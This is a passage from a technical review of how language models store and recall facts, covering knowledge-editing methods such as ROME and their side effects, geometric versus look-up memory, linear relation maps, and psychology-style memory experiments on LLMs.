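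The edit may not have caused all of these failures. Balesni and colleagues found that unedited models often can't combine two facts they learned separately. But Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in a prompt that began "Imagine that". With LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME. The models could thus work out many consequences of a fact given in the prompt that they missed when it was written into a weight matrix.

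Poor reasoning also can't explain why an edit to Prince's siblings should change the answer about his mother. ROME's design suggests a reason. Its key represents the subject, averaged over many contexts, and not the subject together with one relation, so the layer will tend to return the new value whatever a prompt asks about Prince. The penalty in the second step protects how the model completes "Prince is a", but not each of its other answers about him.

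### Damage to other entities

An edit can also affect unrelated entities. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied how this happens in a small transformer trained on invented facts. They arranged 2,048 entities in a ring, in three orders. Each fact identified the entity one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise of another in one of the orders. After training, the model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the order, and its hidden states also formed a ring.

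The researchers then used ROME to change single facts. When they corrected a fact that the model had got wrong, its accuracy on other facts fell by about 22 percentage points on average. When they replaced a true fact with a false one, accuracy fell by about 2 points if the new answer was one place away from the old one, about 67 if it was two places away, and about 75 if it was three or four. Accuracy fell almost as much in the two orders that the edit didn't concern.

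To measure what had happened inside the model, they listed the distances between all pairs of entities' hidden states in a matrix, $D_0$ before the edit and $D_1$ after it. The distortion is the size of the change relative to the original distances:

$$R=\frac{\lVert D_1-D_0\rVert}{\lVert D_0\rVert}$$

Edits that moved the answer by two places caused about twelve times as much distortion as edits that moved it by one. Among the corrective edits, those that distorted the ring more also reduced accuracy more, and distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. One would expect it of geometric memory, in which the relative positions of embeddings store the associations.

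A two-layer model trained only on rings is probably much more fragile than a large language model. Nishi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that the month eight months after January is August. The hidden states for the months lost their ring shape, but the model's score on a general reasoning test fell only gradually as the false answers moved further from the true ones. ROME's results on CounterFact show that a single edit to a large model usually does far less damage than the synthetic experiment might suggest.

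### Copies, paths and entity cells

One reply to these results is that a model may store the same fact in several places, so tracing might find one copy while an edit works through another. Hase and colleagues themselves suggested that many layers could store a fact, though only some happen to do so.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a small set of layers that could process Merkel's name well enough for the model to answer "German". They gave the other layers hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those other layers to process Merkel's name.

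A single layer was usually not enough. The sets of layers averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and often skipped layers in between. For 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, a different set also worked. These backup sets were longer and ended much deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model uses them when nobody interferes with it, or whether they are merely left over from training.

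This supports the reply but changes the defenders' claim. If recall needs several layers and can take different routes, a fact isn't an entry that an engineer can look up. This account also doesn't explain why single-layer edits succeed, since a backup copy should sometimes restore the old answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a necessary step in processing the subject, though the knowledge may be stored elsewhere.

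There is better evidence that some models have localised access points for entities. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for hidden units that respond selectively to one person or thing, and found candidates in the early layers of all seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, the units still responded when an entity's name was misspelled, shortened to an acronym or written in another language, and intervening on them affected the recall of facts. The causal evidence in the other six models was weaker. Such a unit would identify who or what a prompt is about, which is useful for finding a key, but it wouldn't by itself hold the separate fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German.

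### Editing methods since ROME

Another reply is that ROME was an early method and better ones may not share its failures. Later methods from the same family, such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit, add constraints to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods on four datasets and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Afterwards, the model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

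All nine methods failed this test on all four datasets. After an edit based on the negative statement, that her mother tongue is not English, the model still tended to answer "English" to the positive question. The methods also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. An edit therefore seems to create a bare association between "Darrieux" and "English", regardless of the word "not". This result applies only to what the methods add to a model, which may have learned its original facts in a different form.

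*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ROME with a newer method, AlphaEdit, on facts about events. AlphaEdit preserved more of the model's other knowledge but was slightly worse at making the new facts usable. On questions that the edits shouldn't affect, an unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7, and the score fell to 23.4 after editing with ROME and 40.6 with AlphaEdit. On questions about the consequences of the edits, the score rose from 7.1 to 17.4 with ROME and 14.6 with AlphaEdit. The performance of every method the paper tested eventually declined as the number of edits grew.

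Standard tests can miss this damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of random guessing, although every edit had succeeded and the usual checks on unrelated facts had found no problem.

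Anand also measured how strongly a model preferred its own learned answer to a different one given in a passage. This preference normally varies from fact to fact. After 1,000 cautious edits with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged. But its preferences on unedited facts varied 36% less, so the model had become less selective about which passages to follow. With MEMIT, edits to several layers together caused the damage, and no single layer's edits reproduced it.

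In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested edited models on slightly altered embeddings and also found changes that ordinary test questions missed. Their addition to existing methods limits these changes, and it preserved more of the model's knowledge without making the edits less accurate. Engineers can thus make a small number of useful edits, and methods are still improving. But none of these evaluations shows that they can replace facts one after another as if the facts were separate entries in a table.

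### What a successful edit proves

Even an edit with no side effects wouldn't prove that the fact had been stored where the engineer made the change. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how misleading a successful edit can be. They studied truthfulness, not single facts, in Alpaca-7B. Earlier researchers had made a similar model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which seemed to encode whether an answer was true. When Wang and Veitch made the same kind of adjustment to 16 random heads, it had much less effect, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

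They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the model's attention layers as a whole, but it often worked equally well at the 16 random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough. The original difference had come from the weakness of the first kind of adjustment, not from where the model encoded truthfulness.

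ROME's second step is open to the same objection, because it searches for any output vector that makes the model produce "Rome". Such a vector could exist even if the layer had never contributed to the answer "Paris". ROME's success is good evidence that engineers can write a new association into a feed-forward matrix by treating it as an associative memory, but it doesn't establish whether the model was already using that matrix to store the old fact.

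Deleting a fact should be a more direct test than replacing it, because if certain weights hold the fact, they should be the best place to remove it from. Hase and colleagues tried this as one of their five versions of the task, training GPT-J to give the correct answer a lower probability. Knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped predict which layer to edit to erase it.

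## Whether facts are stored as separate links or in the positions of concepts

When Nishi and colleagues edited one fact in a small transformer, the hidden states of many other entities moved too. That would be surprising if the model stored each fact separately. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues argue in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026) that a model can instead store facts in the positions of its embeddings, so that related items lie close together even if no training example paired them.

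They call this geometric memory and contrast it with "associative memory", by which they mean only look-up storage, where each association has a separate entry and the embeddings don't reveal which items go together. Under the broader definition that covers Hopfield networks and matrix memories, a geometric memory is associative too, since it can return the item that best matches a cue.

### Two ways to store a chain

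Suppose a model has to memorise which items are neighbours in the chain a–b–c–d. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of item $u$, and let $f(u)[v]$ be the score the model gives to $v$ when the cue is $u$. In look-up storage,

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top$$

where $E$ lists the neighbouring pairs in both directions. This is the outer-product memory described earlier. If the embeddings have length one and are at right angles, the cue a gives b, c and d scores of 1, 0 and 0. Nothing in these scores shows that c is nearer to a than d is.

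Geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no matrix between the embeddings:

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

The embeddings themselves must therefore have positions that give neighbours high scores. One way to find such positions starts from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for each neighbouring pair and a 0 everywhere else. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the four items that $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalues are the scaling factors, here about 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62. All four together reproduce $A$ exactly. Keeping only the two positive ones gives each item two coordinates:

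| Item | Position | Score when the cue is a |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.47, 0.47) | 0.45 |
| b | (0.77, 0.29) | 0.50 |
| c | (0.77, −0.29) | 0.22 |
| d | (0.47, −0.47) | 0.00 |

Now c scores higher than d, although the model never saw a paired with either. Restoring the two discarded eigenvalues would add 0.50 to b's score and subtract 0.22 from c's, which would reproduce the exact table. Geometric memory is therefore less precise but contains information about distance. With a as the cue, b scores only slightly higher than a itself, and with b as the cue, b scores highest. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that real networks usually suppress such self-matches by other means.

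### Finding a path in one step

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for geometric memory with a path-star graph, a set of equally long paths that start at one central node and share no other node. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this graph in 2024 so that models that learn by predicting the next token would fail on it. In their version, each prompt lists the links of a new graph and names the node at the end of one path, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to that node. Transformers fail at this even on tiny graphs.

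The newer experiment stores the graph in the model's weights by drawing all the examples from one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes. In some examples, the model predicts a neighbour of a given node, and these cover every link in both directions. In others, it predicts the path from the centre to a given end node. In the strictest version, the researchers used 75% of the paths for training and trained the model to predict only the first step, so it had to pick which of several thousand nodes next to the centre leads to the given end node. They then tested it on the remaining paths, where it had seen every link but never an end node together with its first step.

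Accuracy on the unseen paths was as high as 100%, whereas random guessing would succeed about once in several thousand tries. Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

This result is hard to explain with look-up storage. The model would have to look up the node before the end node, then the node before that, for up to ten steps, without writing anything down. A transformer can represent such a chain of look-ups, but the chain would be hard to learn. The training signal depends only on the final answer, and a chain with nine correct look-ups out of ten gives an answer as wrong as a chain with none. The gradient therefore offers almost no guidance, while the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. Earlier experiments made learning easier through shorter practice paths, training on the intermediate steps, or overlap between training and test paths,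 but this design removes all of these.

With geometric memory, solving the problem takes one step. If the nodes of each path lie close together, the model only has to choose the neighbour of the centre that is closest to the end node. The embeddings had this structure, since end nodes were more similar to the first nodes of their own paths than to those of other paths. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random starting values, the same model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the training data. They call this preliminary evidence that look-up storage can't support the task. Existing proofs that chains are hard to learn mostly concern the worst case in a family of tasks, and nobody has proved that the chain in this task is hard to learn.

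This success is consistent with the failures of two-step recall described earlier, because a path-star graph has only one kind of link. The answer depends only on which path a node belongs to, so the closeness of embeddings is enough to find it. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to follow two kinds of link, a marriage and then a birthplace. Even if Russ's embedding were close to a city's, that wouldn't show whether Russ, his spouse or his employer came from there.

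### Why training produces a geometry

Both kinds of storage can reproduce every link, so something in training must favour one over the other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four explanations and rejected them all.

A geometry also formed when the researchers trained models only on links, so path-finding examples do not seem necessary for a model to learn the overall shape of the graph. With further training on the first steps of paths, these models reached high accuracy on unseen paths but soon lost it.

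A lack of room for a look-up table does not seem to explain the geometry. Under the capacity theory for feed-forward layers, a model with an embedding size of about 400 can store roughly 160,000 pairs, enough for the large graphs. Much smaller networks learned every link by look-up when the researchers froze the embeddings. When the researchers let the embeddings change, a geometry formed even without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorisation.

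In a wide network, training found a table of separate links in two steps but took about 100 to find a geometry, which stores facts in the positions of concepts. Models may therefore store links as a table first and reorganise them later.

The remaining possibility, that a geometry is more compact, is false for some graphs. For 16 items in a ring, a table needs 4 bits to record each item's next neighbour, which is 64 bits in total, or 128 if it stores both directions. A geometry with two coordinates per item and eight possible values per coordinate needs 96 bits. A table becomes wasteful only when there are many more links than items.

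For a positive account, the researchers turned to a simpler network based on Node2Vec, a method for turning a graph into embeddings. It scores pairs by the dot product of their embeddings and has no matrix in which to keep an ordinary look-up table. If the rows of $V$ are the embeddings, each training step changes them by

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C V,\qquad C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $D^{-1}A$ contains the correct probabilities, with each neighbour equally likely, and $P$ contains the network's current predictions. If the embeddings start out long enough and nearly at right angles to one another, each item mostly predicts itself. Training then shrinks the patterns in the embeddings, and those in which neighbours have very different values shrink fastest. As the embeddings begin to overlap, the predictions spread to neighbours, and $C$ approaches zero for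 the broad patterns, in which neighbours have similar values, so those patterns stop shrinking. This preference for a graph's leading eigenvectors is called spectral bias. For a ring, the network kept only two of the 100 available dimensions, which is enough to arrange the items in a circle.

The broad patterns carry information about distant items because they also dominate the counts of longer routes. Each entry of $A^\ell$ counts the $\ell$-step routes between two nodes, and the eigenvalues of $A^\ell$ are those of $A$ raised to the power $\ell$. In the four-item chain, the larger positive eigenvalue of $A$ is 2.6 times the smaller, but for $A^3$, which counts three-step routes, the ratio is about 18.

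Earlier theories attributed spectral bias to narrow embeddings, explicit regularisation or training on longer routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it without any of these, but they proved only part of their explanation, and the rest describes what they observed in small graphs. It also doesn't explain why a transformer tends to store facts in the positions of concepts rather than as separate links, because the two kinds of storage don't compete in the same way in the simpler network.

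### How far the result reaches

The experiments used abstract symbols and small to medium models trained from scratch, mostly on one shape of graph. On a harder version with a branch at every node, the models scored above chance. On the large graphs, the model failed if it saw each link only in the forward direction, which the researchers connect with the reversal curse. It could still form a geometry from one direction when the graphs were small. The researchers say it is far from obvious that the findings extend to natural language, where names span several tokens and texts describe relationships in many ways.

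Which kind of storage a network uses also depends on the training settings. For a small ring, larger starting embeddings and a low learning rate were enough to produce a pure look-up table. Where transformers did form a geometry, it was less orderly than in the simpler network, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of storage. Some of the disorder also arises because deeper networks can use the negative eigenvalues, which place neighbours far apart in some directions and so reduce the problem of self-matches. The embeddings then look irregular, but a suitable measurement can still recover the graph.

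These results weaken the view that models store facts as separate links, even for memorised arbitrary pairs, where it should fit best. If embeddings come to reflect the links, theories that assume random embeddings may misjudge how much a model can store.

The semantic network, however, gains some support. In Collins and Loftus's theory, activation spreads from concept a to concept c through concept b. In a geometry, a and c are already close, which could produce similar behaviour without spreading. But these distances have no labels or direction, so the geometry would need some equivalent of typed links to support inference.

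### Positions that hold several relations

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how positions could hold labelled facts. In their construction, the embedding of a subject $x$ is the sum of its answers for all $R$ relations:

$$\Phi(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}B_r\,a_r(x)$$

Here $a_r(x)$ is the vector for the answer to relation $r$, such as a birthplace or an occupation, and $B_r$ places it in a part of the embedding reserved for that relation. The feed-forward layer only selects the part for the relation being queried and stores no facts itself. The embedding size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so doubling the subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The facts still take up space in the embeddings, since each subject has its own.

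To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects. For 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough when the embeddings were learned, compared with 512 when they stayed random. The researchers then wrote new invented facts into the embeddings and left the rest of the network unchanged. Without further training, the transformer answered many questions about these facts correctly, so its feed-forward layer had learned a general way of selecting answers.

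The errors also differed between the two kinds of storage. When learned embeddings were too small, most wrong answers were correct for the same subject but a different relation, as if a model asked for someone's birthplace gave their occupation. At an accuracy of about 57%, such answers made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with random ones. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two kinds of storage apart by behaviour, though nobody has yet tried it on large pretrained models.

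With several relations, chained questions again require a larger model. To answer any question of $k$ steps in one pass, the embeddings in this construction have to hold the answers for every possible sequence of relations, so their size grows as $R^k$, where $R$ is the number of relations. With 16 relations, there are 4,096 sequences of three steps. The alternative is a feed-forward layer wide enough to look up every fact. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model can't do much better in general unless it writes down intermediate steps. If it writes down each intermediate answer, it can reuse the same small embeddings for the next step. This fits with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models needed to write down the intermediate person.

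In real models, the researchers found weaker evidence. They trained linear probes to predict the first token of the correct answer from the subject's hidden state alone. They tested the probes on a standard set of facts from Wikipedia, limited to those each model knew. In three models, the probes were right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. This shows that the hidden state contains the information in a simple form, but not that the models use it.

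### Relations as linear maps

If a model had typed links, each relation might correspond to one fixed operation that takes any subject to the right object. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such operations in the form of a linear map with a constant added:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta W_r s+b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and the output approximates the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. For each relation, the researchers took eight examples, such as musicians and their instruments, and calculated how a small change to $s$ changes the final hidden state. They averaged the results to get $W_r$ and calculated $b_r$ in the same way. The factor $\beta$ corrects $W_r$, which tends to underestimate the size of the change.

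The study tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, and used only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same first token as the full model for a majority of subjects. The map also failed on some relations that the model answered well. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method in the study matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

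The researchers also inverted the maps to check whether they reflect how the model works. From the map for instruments, they calculated how to change the hidden state for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits succeeded more often for relations that the maps fitted well. For nearly all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model's ordinary answers. This is better evidence for typed links than word similarity is, because each edit depends on the relation and changes a particular answer.

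But the labels are coarser than those of a semantic network. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. A map often worked on other relations with the same type of answer. For example, the map for the typical gender of an occupation predicted the gender associated with a personal characteristic better than that relation's own map did. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties, such as gender or country, from many kinds of subject. They also compressed all 47 maps from about 788 million numbers to under a million with little loss of accuracy.

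A map that extracts "the country that goes with this" is closer to a labelled link than a bare association is, but it might not distinguish between the country where a dish originated and the country where people eat it most. Collins and Quillian's network would store these two relations as different links.

Newer work suggests that how well a map fits depends mostly on the subject. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model. The maps matched the model's answers 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries and 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers then used a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", to measure which words the model was likely to produce about each subject when no relation was specified. Across 28 relations, the prominence of the answer in this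 test correlated at 0.74 with the fit of the map. A linear map thus seems to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state.

The number of possible answers also affects how well the maps do. They did better than expected for the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, and worse for fathers and chief executives, where there are hundreds. Some scores overstate the maps' success because the test counts only the first token. When asked which university a person attended, the model began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match that token without identifying the university.

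Rohweder and colleagues also point out that a large model could use both look-up and geometry. Look-up in the early and middle layers could produce the position from which later layers select an answer. Two results support this. Hernandez and colleagues' maps worked poorly on the subject's initial embedding, before the early layers had added anything, and Ravfogel and colleagues' probes were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through the models. If so, the weights of the earlier layers still have to store the facts.

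### Hierarchies in the embeddings

The original semantic network was organized mainly around the "is a" relation, which also has a geometric counterpart. Park and colleagues found that the vectors a language model uses to score output tokens reflect hierarchies of concepts. They proposed that the vector for "bird" is the sum of a component for animals in general and a perpendicular component that distinguishes birds from other animals. Moving from "bird" towards "fish" would then change the kind of animal but leave the general animal component unchanged. This structure would make it possible to tell the general concept from the specific one, which distance alone does not.

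Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a simpler explanation based on how often words occur near each other. They compared this frequency with the words' distance in WordNet's hierarchy. After they adjusted for how common each word is, the tendency of two words to occur together fell by roughly 70% with each extra link between them. They also proved that if this tendency depends only on distance and decreases with it, the leading eigenvectors of a regular tree separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later.

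In their example, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The first eigenvector gives every word a similar value. The second separates the plants from the animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The pattern appeared both in word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same kind of spectral structure for arbitrary graphs, although ordinary text provides many more clues about the hierarchy than a list of links does.

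Park and colleagues' method applies only to concepts whose names are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to the middle layers of models and to names of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, who belongs to the class of baseball players.

Nava and Wyart's result makes it harder to treat this geometry as evidence that a model reasons with "is a" links. Word2vec produces much the same arrangement, but it is only a table of word vectors and has no way to infer that a canary has skin because animals do. A language model might use the arrangement for that inference. To show that it does, researchers would have to change a concept's position in the hierarchy and see whether its inherited properties change too.

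## Whether models recall as associative memories do

Psychologists have inferred how human memory works largely from its errors and delays, and researchers have repeated many of their experiments on language models. Benzon's trials with the Gettysburg Address were an informal example. Kinney used a model's networks to predict human reaction times, but the experiments below measure the model's own recall.

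Most of these experiments give a model a list in the prompt and then ask about it, so they test attention, which searches the prompt, and reveal much less about the facts stored in the weights.

### The fan effect

Suppose a person learns that the lawyer is in the park, the lawyer is in the church, and the doctor is in the bank. That person will take longer to confirm a fact about the lawyer than the one about the doctor. John R. Anderson reported this in 1974 and called it the fan effect, the fan being the number of facts linked to an item. ACT-R, Anderson's later theory of memory, gives a formula for how a concept's links share its activation:

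$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji},\qquad S_{ji} = S - \ln(\mathrm{fan}_j)$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of fact $i$, $B_i$ is its baseline, and the cues $j$ are the parts of the question, such as "lawyer" and "park". $W_j$ is each cue's share of a fixed total of activation, and $S$ is the greatest strength a link can have. If the total is 1 and there are two cues, raising both fans from 1 to 2 lowers $A_i$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. Raising both from 1 to 20 lowers it by about 3.

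In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of 32 facts about people and places. They then asked it about each fact and about 32 false statements that recombined the same people and places. The model was right 99.1% of the time when every person and place appeared once, and 91.5% when each appeared twice. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed a similar trend but made more errors.

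Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model loses true facts or accepts false ones, so the researchers ran a larger test with fans of 1 to 20. They used invented names for objects and locations, which the model couldn't have met in training. Each of five lists had 980 facts. For every question $q$, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, "old" for a fact on the list and "new" for any other:

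$$a(q)=\log\frac{P(\text{old}\mid q)}{P(\text{new}\mid q)}$$

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied facts accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined facts accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Average $a(q)$ for studied facts | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average $a(q)$ for recombined facts | −4.7 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 kept recognising the facts it had read, but at a fan of 20 it also accepted about half of the false ones. According to the ACT-R formula, the evidence for studied facts should have weakened as the fan grew, but it became slightly stronger.

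Cao and colleagues think the results fit global matching better. In such theories, an item seems familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything on the list, and no activation spreads along links. Suppose a complete match counts as 1 and a match in one part counts as 0.2. At a fan of 1, a recombined fact partly matches two studied facts, for a total of 0.4. At a fan of 4, it partly matches eight, for a total of 1.6. The total for a studied fact also rises, from 1 to 2.2. This simple version predicts the right directions, but it predicts equal rises, whereas the evidence for recombined facts rose much more. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to the data in detail.

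Two things complicate the result. A name with a fan of 20 also appears 20 times on the list, so the model may have been responding to how often it had seen the name rather than to the number of different partners. The model also accepted more false facts as the test went on, from 12.7% in the first stretch to 64.9% in the last. The test mixed the fans at random, so they can't explain this increase, which probably came from the growing prompt.

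Human data don't fit ACT-R perfectly either. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, people accepted 9% of related false facts at a fan of 1 and 22% at a fan of 4, but their acceptance of true facts did not consistently decline as fan increased.

*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same asymmetry incidentally. The study repeated Anderson's design with two open models, Mistral and SOLAR. The models were less confident in denying a false statement about a person when more facts on the list mentioned that person. For facts that were on the list, the number of mentions had no significant effect on the models' confidence.

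In a matrix memory, partial overlaps between keys add up much as partial matches do in global matching. The fan results therefore support the idea that items in a prompt interfere with each other, but count against the version of the associative view in which a concept divides its activation among its links. The model wrongly accepts a pair because both halves are familiar, so the errors are also failures of binding.

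### Related words that were never on the list

If people study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", many will later say that it included "sleep". Psychologists call this the DRM effect, after Deese, Roediger and McDermott. A common explanation is spreading activation, in which each word studied activates "sleep" a little, until it seems as familiar as the words on the list.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six open models 12 lists of this kind and then asked about 168 words, one at a time. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words. The table shows how often each model wrongly said that it had seen a word:

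| Model | Related words, such as "sleep" | Other unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People accept about 70% of the related words on the lists that de Langis and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect, which seems generous for a rate of less than one word in eight. The two open models they tested accepted no related words at all. Only Gemma 2 9B shows a sizeable effect, and the larger models are nearly immune. (These lists are also famous, so a model may have read about the trick.)

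The related words are nevertheless hard to tell apart from the studied ones inside a model. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, found that Qwen2.5 7B rejected every related word, although in its hidden states these words lay among the words on the list. They proved that some memories can't avoid the error. Suppose a memory gives each word's vector $x$ a score $w\cdot x$ and accepts the word if the score is at least $\tau$. If the vector $c$ for "sleep" is a weighted average of the studied vectors $x_i$, with positive weights $a_i$ that sum to one, then

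$$w\cdot c=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\;\ge\;\tau$$

Any threshold that accepts all the studied words must therefore accept "sleep" too. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports a test of a similarity-based memory on 24 published lists, using vectors from a text-retrieval model. With the threshold set to reject all unrelated words, the memory accepted 58.3% of the related ones, close to a human rate of about 55%. It had no links between words and no spreading activation, so the human pattern doesn't require a semantic network.

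Barman and colleagues attribute the language model's correct answers to explicit checking of the list. A simpler explanation may be that attention's weights are sharp enough for one exact match to outweigh many near ones. The model's rejection of "sleep" would then not be evidence against the associative account of attention, though it does count against the idea that models recall by letting activation build up.

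*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) compares two kinds of memory within the same model. The researchers tested Qwen3.5 4B and Falcon-H1 3B, which combine attention with layers that compress the prompt into a fixed-size state. After a model had read some text, they deleted either attention's stored keys and values or the compressed state, then asked the model a question.

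With only the keys and values, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items, and they rejected "sleep". With only the compressed state, they couldn't look up any items, and they accepted "sleep" far more often than unrelated words. They also made a kind of mistake that people make, tending to accept "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", though they rarely accepted it when only one of its parts had appeared.

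Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that didn't occur in training, which may exaggerate the contrast. But one would expect this contrast between a memory that keeps items as separate entries and one that superimposes them. The superimposed memory produces the more humanlike errors, and an ordinary transformer doesn't store its prompt in that kind of memory.

### Position, list length and nonsense words

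People who freely recall a list of words do best on those at the beginning and end, so their accuracy by position forms a U-shaped curve. Cao and colleagues found no such curve in GPT-4.1, which recognised every studied word in lists of 12. They count this as a difference from people, but a perfect score would hide any curve, and the human curve is also flatter in recognition tests like this one. In the binding experiments with longer lists, models did lose track of positions in the middle.

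People also remember words better than nonsense. When the researchers replaced the words for people, places or both with random strings, such as "s3mc01m" for "library", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.8%, though Mistral 7B did badly in some of these conditions. In this respect GPT-4.1 differs from people but resembles a mathematical associative memory, in which a random key works at least as well as a meaningful one because it overlaps less with other keys.

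GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the list grew from 32 facts to 40, as interference would predict. Cao and colleagues count this as a similarity to people in their summary, but they also note that the effect is small or absent in well-controlled studies of human recognition. Repeating one fact up to five times didn't noticeably harm recognition of the others, which matches human recognition.

### Priming

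A language model does the same amount of computation for every word, so researchers can't look for priming in its reaction times. Instead, they usually measure how much a word such as "doctor" raises the probability of "nurse". *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2020) tested BERT on word pairs that prime people and found that a single related word could prime its predictions too.

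*Different kinds of cognitive plausibility* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2 with brain recordings of the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is harder to process. The recordings came from 44 people who read sentences with four kinds of ending. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" ended in "wrong", the related word "incorrect", the unrelated word "lonely" or the implausible word "screened". The N400 increased in that order.

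The researchers predicted it from each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the word:

$$S(w_i)=-\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

GPT-2's surprisal reproduced the whole order. An older recurrent network, which reads text through a single running state, didn't separate "incorrect" from "lonely". GPT-2's surprisal was also lower for words whose embeddings resembled those of the earlier words in the sentence (correlation −0.48, versus −0.20 for the older network). Adding this resemblance as a separate predictor improved the older network's fit to the brain data but not GPT-2's, presumably because GPT-2's probabilities already reflected it.

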